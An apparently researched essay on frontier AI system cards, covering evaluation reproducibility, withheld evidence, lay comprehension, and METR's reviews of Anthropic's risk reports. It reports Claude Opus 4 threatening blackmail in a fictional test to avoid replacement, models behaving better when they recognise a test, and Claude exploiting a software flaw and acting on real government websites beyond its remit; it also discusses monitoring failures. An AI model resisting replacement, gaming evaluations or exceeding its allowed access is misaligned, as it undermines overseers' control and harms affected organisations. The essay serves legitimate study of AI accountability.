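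Developers also used to report more. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, which suggests that companies could report these figures but chose to stop. They describe a similar but less steady decline for bias. In the third quarter of 2025, the last quarter they covered, the average score for reporting on bias was 1.09, the highest since early 2023.

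The team interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One company employee said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but such motives could explain the decline even if technical difficulty played no part.

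*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), a larger study, suggests that researchers would struggle to repeat most published results on any subject. It covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% were missing at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template, the limit on answer length or the amount of randomness in the model's word choice. In paired reports from developers and outsiders, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none.

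Researchers can sometimes make up for missing settings by comparing scores from different sources. That is rarely possible here, because 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% limit in about half of the cases. The study relies partly on a database that volunteers help to fill, so some settings may be missing only because nobody copied them from the original report. Most of the benchmarks it covers also have nothing to do with severe risks.

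Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the claims that matter most are the hardest to check. Outsiders can often rerun a test of general knowledge because its questions are public. But a claim that a model gave testers no worrying help with weapons usually comes as a few paragraphs that include neither the method nor the threshold. The researchers call this an "evidential inversion". They based their ranking of claims on judgement and other work, including the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and didn't count cases themselves.

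Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure available, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the results behind the main safety claims.

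Under one proposal, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, would sort safety claims by how much evidence their authors can share. Authors would publish their test materials by default. If publication would be dangerous, they would show the materials to a confidential panel. If they couldn't do that either, they could still describe what they found, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release. The last rule is the most useful for system cards, because it makes the strength of a claim depend on how far others can check it. But a conference can enforce the rule only for submitted papers, and companies don't need a conference's approval to publish a card.

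### Should the evidence be public?

An auditor with private access could check a claim without the company publishing anything sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for this approach, in which outside experts verify companies' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes levels of access, from a company's bare assertions about its internal tests to its full internal reports.

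Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to verify claims about the risk that people lose control of AI systems (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, September 2026). Financial auditors can apply accounting rules that their profession has already agreed on, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model behave better or just taught it to pass the tests. Cotra also finds the companies' claims too vague to prove or disprove.

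If auditors have no agreed method, their verdict depends on their own judgement, and the public cannot assess it without the evidence. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. She expects three benefits. Rival companies could learn from one another's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to discuss in private. Scientists with no stake in faster development could help set standards. And outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

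Others share her premise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating frontier systems as "not fully mature". But the premise is a stronger reason to publish evidence about loss of control than about biology. Records of a session on weapons design might help an attacker. A description of how a company monitors its own models is usually less risky, although it could still reveal trade secrets or ways around the monitoring. A confidential panel may be the only way to check the most dangerous biological evidence.

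Companies can reply that their cards contain far more research detail than any law requires. Anthropic's September card has more than 200 pages, including about 49 that assess the model's alignment, 27 its welfare, and 40 its capabilities. California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to report on welfare or coding skill, so a company writing only for regulators would have little reason to publish those chapters.

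The reply is good evidence that Anthropic has researchers in mind, but it doesn't answer Cotra's complaint. She talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' cards for help with practical problems such as monitoring, and she reports that the cards generally don't give them enough detail. A long card can still leave out the evidence its conclusions depend on. For example, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 isn't close to replacing its senior researchers, partly because of cases where the model fell short in everyday work, but it describes those cases only in general terms.

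Under the EU Code, the AI Office privately receives samples from each relevant evaluation, but Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the public reports from 2025. The AI Office can therefore see test material that is unavailable to the outside scientists who could help it interpret the answers.

Cotra accepts that investigators can't publish everything. She points to METR's own report on the attack on Hugging Face, which has an appendix on its methods but leaves out the prompts and the code. She believes a careful reader can interpret the report's evidence about as well as she can, though that reader couldn't rerun METR's analysis.

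## Can lawmakers and the public use the cards?

Few legislators have the time or training to work through a long system card and find the weak points in its argument, as a researcher can, and most ordinary AI users don't seem to know that the cards exist. In tests of other documents about AI systems, non-specialists did better with short texts in plain language. Nobody appears to have published a test of a current frontier card on lay readers. The public probably learns about the cards' contents mostly from journalists and commentators.

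### Who knows that the cards exist

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI models or products, and 56 who work on or advise on AI policy.

| Share of each group | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
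| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Say current transparency practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

Awareness is probably lower among the general public. Smith and colleagues found most of the users through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and its members may know more about technology than the average person. They reached the policymakers mainly through personal contacts, so a typical legislator may be less familiar with the cards than these policymakers were.

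Users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. That gap is much smaller than the gap in awareness, but the ratings leave out the 71% of users who did not know of the cards and might find them far harder to follow.

### What non-specialists understand

The most direct test of a real model card concerns a much simpler model than a frontier system. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. Each analyst thought aloud while reading the existing card for a small language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half couldn't correctly say what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier, and one mistook a set of training data for the model itself. Three of those who got it right weren't confident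 in their answer.

The researchers then demonstrated their own card. It had a plain summary, hid technical details until the reader opened them, and let readers type in sentences to see how the model would label them. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand. The comparison somewhat favoured the new card, because every analyst saw it second, after studying the same model.

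The new design helped less with ethics and safety. One analyst asked how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another read "bias" as a technical term for a statistical fault unrelated to discrimination. A developer could clarify "bias" with a definition, but explaining unintended uses requires examples from the reader's own work.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance specialists and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. The researchers invented two supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Each participant read a short card about one system and a full report about the other, and wrote an email for or against each system. Two of the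 researchers scored the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance specialists | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public wrote better emails with the card than compliance specialists did with the report, although the groups had slightly different instructions. The specialists gained more from the card than the public did, so companies might help expert readers too by writing shorter documents. The scoring may have exaggerated the benefit because it rewarded emails that covered risks, benefits and precautions, which the card sets out side by side. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision.

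Shortening a card may also reduce readers' trust in the AI. Bracamonte and colleagues ran an experiment in which they showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of a model card, according to Bogucka and colleagues. Readers found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version made them trust the AI slightly less. If the same is true of frontier models, a company could gain a little trust by publishing a long card that few people understand.

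These experiments can't show how well lay readers would understand the card for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. A frontier card covers far more tests than the documents in either study, which probably makes it harder to understand. But most people already know roughly what a chatbot does, whereas the analysts in 2022 were confused about what their model did. A company could find out at little cost by giving its full card to some readers and its summary to others, then asking both groups what the model's main risks are. In a 2025 comment on model cards for health AI, Gilbert, Adler and colleagues called for this kind of user testing and for short versions that link to further layers of detail.

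### Cards for policymakers

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warned in March 2024 that "idiosyncratic technical artifacts put a heavy burden on consumers and users", much as dense privacy notices do. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) cites Meta, which listed the sources of its first LLaMA model's training data with percentages but described Llama 2's data only as a new mix from public sources. Readers can't easily tell whether such a gap exists because the developer chose to withhold something or because the models really differ.

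NTIA recommended standard disclosures at several levels of detail, from a public graphic like a food label to confidential information for the government. It also quoted researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who called long model and system cards incredibly important but said they weren't serving users or the people AI affects.

*AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, December 2024) proposes a separate card for lawmakers and officials. The paper, written for the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy forum, illustrates the idea by rewriting part of Meta's card for Llama 3.1.

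| Subject | Meta's card | The plain version |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works | An auto-regressive language model with an optimised transformer architecture | Mathematical functions find relationships between pieces of text and use them to predict the next words |
| Amount of training data | About 15 trillion tokens | Not given |
| Source of the data | Publicly available sources | Downloaded from the internet |
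| Latest data | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Later tuning | Example answers and human feedback, to make the model more helpful and safe | Human feedback, with no purpose given |
| Artificial examples | More than 25 million | Mentioned without a number |

The plain version is easier to read, but a legislator would learn little about Llama from it. Its account of how the model works would fit almost any language model, and it omits the figures that would help a reader compare Llama with its rivals. Brooks and colleagues also dropped the statement that Meta tuned the model for safety, which may be the part most relevant to policy. They added a claim that no human monitored the training process, which isn't in the passages they quote from Meta. They acknowledge that the plain version wouldn't be enough for AI researchers, but say it gives policymakers the basic understanding they need to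 ask follow-up questions.

The proposed card has six fields:

- the purpose of the model
- the origin of its data
- its performance before and after release
- its known limitations, risks and biases
- its likely effects on society
- how it compares with similar models from other countries

The field on society would be hard to fill in well. Brooks and colleagues suggest, for example, considering how a mortgage model could affect schools, but a company would largely be guessing. For the data field, they recommend 26 items from an earlier questionnaire about datasets, which would make it hard to keep the document concise for busy people, as they intend. No field specifically covers safeguards or the decision to release the model, although a lawmaker overseeing frontier models would want to know about both.

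Brooks and colleagues wanted Congress to authorise the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards, to write a card template. Federal agencies could then adapt it and decide whether to require suppliers to use it, and NIST would publicly recognise companies that produced such cards. The proposal relies heavily on companies volunteering, and it takes its vocabulary from an October 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

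A plain version can accompany the technical one. In their Evaluation Cards project, Reuel and colleagues display the same test records in two ways. The research view lists each missing setting by name. The summary view, which readers see first, includes a plain-language note that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. The policy specialists they interviewed all said policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details.

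This loses less information than the rewritten Llama card, because a reader who doubts the summary can switch to the full record. Reuel and colleagues report favourable comments from interviewees but have yet to run systematic usability tests. Their tool also covers only test scores. It couldn't summarise Anthropic's argument that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 weapons threshold, because that argument relies mainly on expert judgement.

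### Do the cards cover what the public worries about?

Plain wording doesn't help readers when a card leaves out information they need. Brooks and colleagues describe an image model with more than a million downloads whose developers trained it on data from LAION, a nonprofit that collects captioned images from the internet. A 2023 study found child sexual abuse material in LAION's data. The model's card warned only of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content" and didn't mention the study.

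Smith and colleagues asked users what matters most in an AI tool, and all three groups most often chose accurate answers and the protection of personal data. The frontier cards give both subjects little space. The Astra card has about one page on false answers, and the Fable 5.1 card has no section on customers' data.

People also want some information that a card can't provide, such as how confident the system is in a particular answer, which would have to appear beside that answer. Users rated a confidence indicator as highly important, but few said their tools had one. This gap between importance and availability was the largest among the 13 features in the survey. A card would be better suited to explaining a model's limits. When users imagined asking a chatbot about their health, 44% put an explanation of its limits among the three most useful features, compared with only 12% for a low-stakes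 question.

Child safety is a more serious gap. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey in which one in 17 American teenagers reported being a victim of deepfake nude images. In a paper for a July 2026 conference, they searched the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators for any reported tests concerning children, explicit sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

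| What the public documents contain | Generators |
|---|---|
| Tests on all three subjects | Sora, Sora 2 |
| Tests on explicit content only | DALL·E 3 |
| A card, but no tests on any of the three | Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image |
| No card | Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma |

Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety. A company's practice can also vary between products. xAI, for example, publishes cards for its text models but had none for Grok Imagine.

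Kale and colleagues warn that developers may have safeguards they haven't documented. US law prohibits deliberately generating child sexual abuse material, even as a test, so developers either test substitute concepts or avoid such tests. A detailed account could also direct offenders to the least protected models. These are reasons to leave out some details, but they don't explain why a company would publish nothing on the subject. A parent comparing these products would find nothing about child safety in the documents for 12 of them.

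The gap extends beyond image generators. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documents for five frontier models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, along with 100 Hugging Face model cards, then developed a system for scoring how complete such documents are. For the models it scored, some of the largest gaps were in reporting on deceptive behaviour, false answers and child safety tests. Language models did the scoring, and safety topics received extra weight, so the results depend partly on the method.

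OpenAI's later Astra card gives deception and related behaviour far more space than the safety of users under 18. The company's November card for its abuse-image classifier covers child safety in depth, but that card is written for platforms that want to detect such images.

### How findings reach the public

Commentators read the cards closely and pass on what they find. Campsie and colleagues single out Zvi Mowshowitz, whose analyses of individual cards are often as long as a book. They admire his analyses but also take them as a sign of how hard the cards have become to follow. A legislator's aide is unlikely to finish a commentary that long either, so they probably influence the public mainly through journalists, advisers and other writers who use them.

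Campsie and colleagues designed trading cards to hold the most useful parts of hundreds of pages. A trading card has room for a benchmark score but little room for the tools and settings used to produce it.

Intermediaries can also get a company to change its practices. Anthropic revised its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 the day after a blogger drew attention to them. But intermediaries choose which findings to pass on, and a surprising result from an artificial test makes a better story than a small change in an error rate.

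The best-known example comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Anthropic had the model play an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of attempts even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values.

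Anthropic said in the card that it designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate therefore applies to a situation built to provoke blackmail, and an employer can't use it to estimate how often Claude would threaten staff.

The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and the technology site TechCrunch used a similar one. Neither headline mentioned a test or a fictional company, so people who saw only the headline could easily have thought that Claude had blackmailed a real engineer. Both articles gave the main qualifications, describing the set-up and explaining that the model had no other way to avoid replacement. TechCrunch also included the 84% figure.

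TechCrunch's headline also named Anthropic, which could make the behaviour look unique to Claude. In June 2025, Anthropic published results from testing 16 models in similar scenarios, and models from OpenAI, Google and other companies also attempted blackmail. But the bad publicity in May had fallen mainly on Anthropic, which had disclosed the problem, and that gives its rivals a reason to publish less.

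Later cards still report tests of this kind, with more discussion of how far to trust them. In its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic considered at length whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised it was being tested. According to Campsie and colleagues, Anthropic now warns that such awareness can reduce confidence in a test as a guide to real-world behaviour.

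The headlines may have encouraged this caution, but Anthropic also had a technical reason, since test results can be misleading when the model recognises the test. The new warnings mainly help specialists judge whether a good result is real. They are unlikely to prevent another misleading headline, because the Opus 4 card already contained the facts the headline writers left out.

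## What is withheld from the public version, and who sees the rest?

AI companies openly say that they withhold safety information that could help attackers or competitors. They seldom mention lawsuits, regulators, investors or bad headlines as reasons, so outsiders have to infer whether these matter from what the companies leave out. A few outside evaluators, most often the nonprofit METR, see more than the public does. In October 2026, METR reported that examples missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report had lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

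### The readers that companies guard against

| Reader | What a company may want to keep from them | Does the company state the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| People seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks | Hazardous details and weak points in safeguards | Yes |
| Competitors | Computing power, training methods and ways to speed up research | Yes |
| Copyright claimants | The sources of training data | No, inferred |
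| Consumer-protection agencies | Specific promises about safeguards | No, inferred |
| Other litigants | Evidence that the company knew about a danger | No, inferred |
| Investors | Problems that could lower the share price | No, inferred |
| Journalists | Striking results and unflattering figures | Rarely, and only in anonymous interviews |
| Future models | Test answers and details of monitoring | Yes for test answers, inferred for monitoring |

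Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information from the public. Although Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as facts about computing power and training.

The concern about attackers also extends to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic doesn't name the organisations involved and gives less detail than it otherwise would, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local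 agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, so officials know things about these cases that the public doesn't.

The security argument for withholding details is much weaker once an agency has fixed the flaw, but an agency that wants to avoid embarrassment may prefer never to disclose them. Readers can't tell which reason accounts for a particular omission.

In March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training compute and data out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety. More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such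 secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, but it could also benefit the public if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. Because the company can act on both motives at once, outsiders cannot separate them.

The evidence about copyright is circumstantial. Meta listed Books3, a collection of books, among the training sources for its first LLaMA model. In July 2023, the writers Richard Kadrey, Christopher Golden and Sarah Silverman sued Meta and used the list in their complaint to argue that the company had copied their work. Llama 2 came out that same month with a vaguer description of its training data, so Meta had probably chosen the wording before this lawsuit. It may have foreseen such a case or been thinking of its competitors.

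It is also hard to show that companies withhold information because they fear the press. The closest thing to an admission is a company employee's remark to Reuel and colleagues about leaving out unflattering environmental figures. But Anthropic kept artificial tests in its cards even after the headlines about blackmail.

Future models are a less obvious audience. Developers train models on internet text, so publishing a test such as Anthropic's RNA puzzle could teach a later model the answers. Published research can also affect a model's behaviour. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that an early version had picked up odd behaviour from transcripts of the company's alignment experiments.

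Claude already reads some of these documents before the public does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment. A detailed account of how a company catches misbehaviour could in principle help a later model avoid detection, so the company has a plausible reason to leave it out. It could also use that reason to avoid describing monitoring that doesn't work well.

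### Public documents as legal evidence

A published safety claim helps a litigant when it differs from what the company did or knew. The Midas Project used OpenAI's own framework and model rating against the company, and California is suing OpenAI over its public assurances about its experiments.

Fear of litigation can make a safety document either vaguer or more candid about failures. The Midas Project's accusation gives a company a reason to make fewer specific commitments, since it could break any that it makes. In the California case, OpenAI allegedly sounded too confident, and a franker account of the incidents might have reduced its legal exposure.

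The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency is investigating possible violations of consumer-protection law, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A system card could matter to such an inquiry if it described a safeguard as effective and internal records showed that the company knew the safeguard often failed. But the reported subpoenas request information, and don't show that the FTC is relying on a statement in any card.

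Cards may also be a poor basis for a deception case. The FTC generally considers how a claim would strike a reasonable consumer, and most of the AI users Smith and colleagues surveyed didn't know system cards existed. Lawyers would probably find it easier to show that consumers relied on an advertisement or a launch page. Business customers who read the card before signing a contract could make a stronger case that it misled them.

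### What investors need to know

Anthropic gained a new group of readers when it prepared to sell shares to the public. By late October 2026, it had filed a registration statement, the disclosure document US law requires for such a sale. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the filing "repeats a lot".

Investors can sue over a false statement or a material omission in a registration statement, so lawyers tend to list every serious danger to the business, including unlikely ones. A system card or risk report instead explains why the company considers a model safe enough to use or release. A company could therefore tell researchers that a catastrophe is unlikely and warn investors that one could ruin it, without contradicting itself.

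Investors also need to know about costs that a safety researcher can ignore. In October, Axios reported Anthropic's warning that the FTC inquiry could bring significant expenses and change how the company designs its models. Both could affect the value of the company's shares without affecting whether a current model can help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic's cards could now matter to its public shareholders too. An alarming test result might lower the share price, while a reassuring claim that later proved false might be cited in a shareholder lawsuit. The company has had public shareholders only since November, so it is too early to tell whether these incentives have changed its cards.

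### What METR saw in the fuller versions

The best evidence about what the public misses comes from evaluators who have read both the public and private versions of a document. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic considered there to be a very low but not negligible risk that these models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR could compare the drafts to see exactly what the public version would leave out.

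The two organisations repeated this arrangement for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received that model's unredacted sabotage report for a review in March, and assessed Anthropic's redactions as well as its argument. The material included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

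That later review examined the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the claim but called the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about staff members' use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and people tend to be poor judges of such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that a reader with only the published summary would have struggled to notice.

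METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had to rely on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Because it expected Anthropic to update the public version, it published two reviews, one of the original text and one that took account of the planned changes. In this case, the weakness of Anthropic's argument mattered more than the redactions.

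### METR's October 2026 review

Withheld evidence played a larger part in the next review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR. In that report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend.

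The three reviewers worked entirely from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. This reassurance may not last, because Anthropic keeps releasing more capable models.

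METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the July models but was much more critical of the argument for it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. A reader who saw only the agreement would miss this criticism, which matters more for future models than the conclusion does.

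Anthropic's internal version also contained examples that the company left out of the public one. These led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report does describe how Anthropic monitors internal use, in an appendix with a section on important limitations. Readers could learn from it that the monitoring had limits, but the examples gave METR a better idea of how serious those limits were.

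Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave the examples out. Detailed accounts of monitoring failures could help an attacker or teach a later model what its developers tend to miss. They would also make the company look worse. Outsiders can't weigh these explanations without seeing the examples, and METR's description is too general for them to judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusion.

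The review is still unusually direct evidence that the public version gave too favourable an impression on one point. It doesn't establish that Anthropic intended this, and the withheld examples didn't change METR's overall view that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, which allowed METR to tell the public that the private evidence was less reassuring. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, METR made small changes in response to the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

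### Evidence that METR couldn't pass on

In November, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of the August report and draws on a private version and extensive other non-public data. The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

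This disagreement matters because a threshold is meant to determine when the company treats a risk more seriously. The public can read METR's view but can't see most of the evidence that METR found most useful in its accompanying assessment of research speed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some items were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

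Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other specialists would be most useful in this situation, which supports Cotra's case for publishing evidence where the science is unsettled. But the strongest argument against publication is also unusually serious here, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could spread the risk that METR was trying to assess.

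Redactions don't always affect a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act outside their developers' control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI's review of METR's 2025 public evaluation of GPT-5 had similarly modest effects. Lucas Sato, who worked on the evaluation, later listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. The reasoning extracts could still have interested researchers who wanted to interpret the model's behaviour themselves.

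Sharing evidence privately can also lead a company to disclose more. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three attacks by Claude, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling records to share with METR, the company discovered that its search had missed some transcripts. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

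Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases of similar or greater severity. METR's access therefore contributed to a public correction before METR had published anything about those records.

But a version written for officials isn't necessarily more candid. Mowshowitz quotes a critic's account of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a faulty set-up best explained incidents of this kind and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the letter better.

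### Who may redact or delay a report

An outside evaluator's access matters less to the public if the company can stop the evaluator from publishing. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new terms for outside evaluators.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment at Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
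| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced in October | Access like an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's team can see | Evaluators have more limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in November | Information within each evaluator's agreed scope | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

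Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company can't veto their conclusions. This improves on the terms of the October review, under which Anthropic could have prevented publication entirely.

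An agreement that limits the reasons for redaction can still let a company redact much of the argument. For the November assessment of AI research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR can still disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether any finding depends significantly on what was removed. The public therefore learns which conclusions it has to take on trust, unlike readers of a company's summary under the EU Code.

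Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A generalist with full access could overlook a biological hazard, and even a specialist's findings are hard to check if nobody else can repeat the test.

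OpenAI described its agreements with the four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. The evaluators have different specialities. For example, Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, while Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people. Each works within an agreed scope, which can matter as much as the right to publish, because an evaluator allowed to examine only one kind of risk may never see the company's most serious problem.

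OpenAI's ability to request a delay is easier to justify when an evaluator has found an unfixed security flaw than when the finding concerns a model people already use. In the second case, customers would keep relying on the company's earlier account during the delay.

### What governments receive

Government testing institutes can examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's description. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 and published a report of an incident during cybersecurity testing. Anthropic left that incident out of its September assessment and planned to analyse it separately, so the public learned about it from the institute before Anthropic published its analysis.

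An institute can observe what a model does in its own tests, but testing doesn't give it the company's record of what went wrong internally. The EU's AI Office is entitled to more documents, because signatories of the Code send it Model Reports with almost no redactions. In the United States, Anthropic briefed the White House about Claude's unintended actions on government websites, but the company decides what to present in a briefing.

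METR works with the UK institute, gives technical assistance to the AI Office and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. Governments benefit from its experience, although its confidentiality agreements may prevent it from sharing particular facts. The overlap also means that several supposedly separate checks may depend on the same few specialists.

### Can auditors replace public evidence?

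*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, argues that public transparency alone can't give people good reason to trust the most capable AI systems, because some of the relevant facts are legitimately confidential and many require expert interpretation. It also argues that people are right to distrust a company that checks its own work, given how that approach has turned out in other industries.

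The proposed solution borrows from financial auditing. Independent experts would examine confidential records, interview staff and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They would assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because good safety results for one model reveal little about weak security or poor decisions elsewhere. They would also state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and withdraw it when those conditions are no longer met.

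The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best practice of January 2026. Auditors still depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and his co-authors recommend this as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader examination of the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
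- Level 3 would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted. They don't consider it technically or organisationally feasible yet.
- Level 4 would allow auditors to rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the findings. This isn't feasible yet either.

By these definitions, METR's October review provides fairly limited assurance, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report. METR's new position inside the company is a step towards Level 2, but it is far from Level 4, since a determined company could withhold important information from six visiting evaluators.

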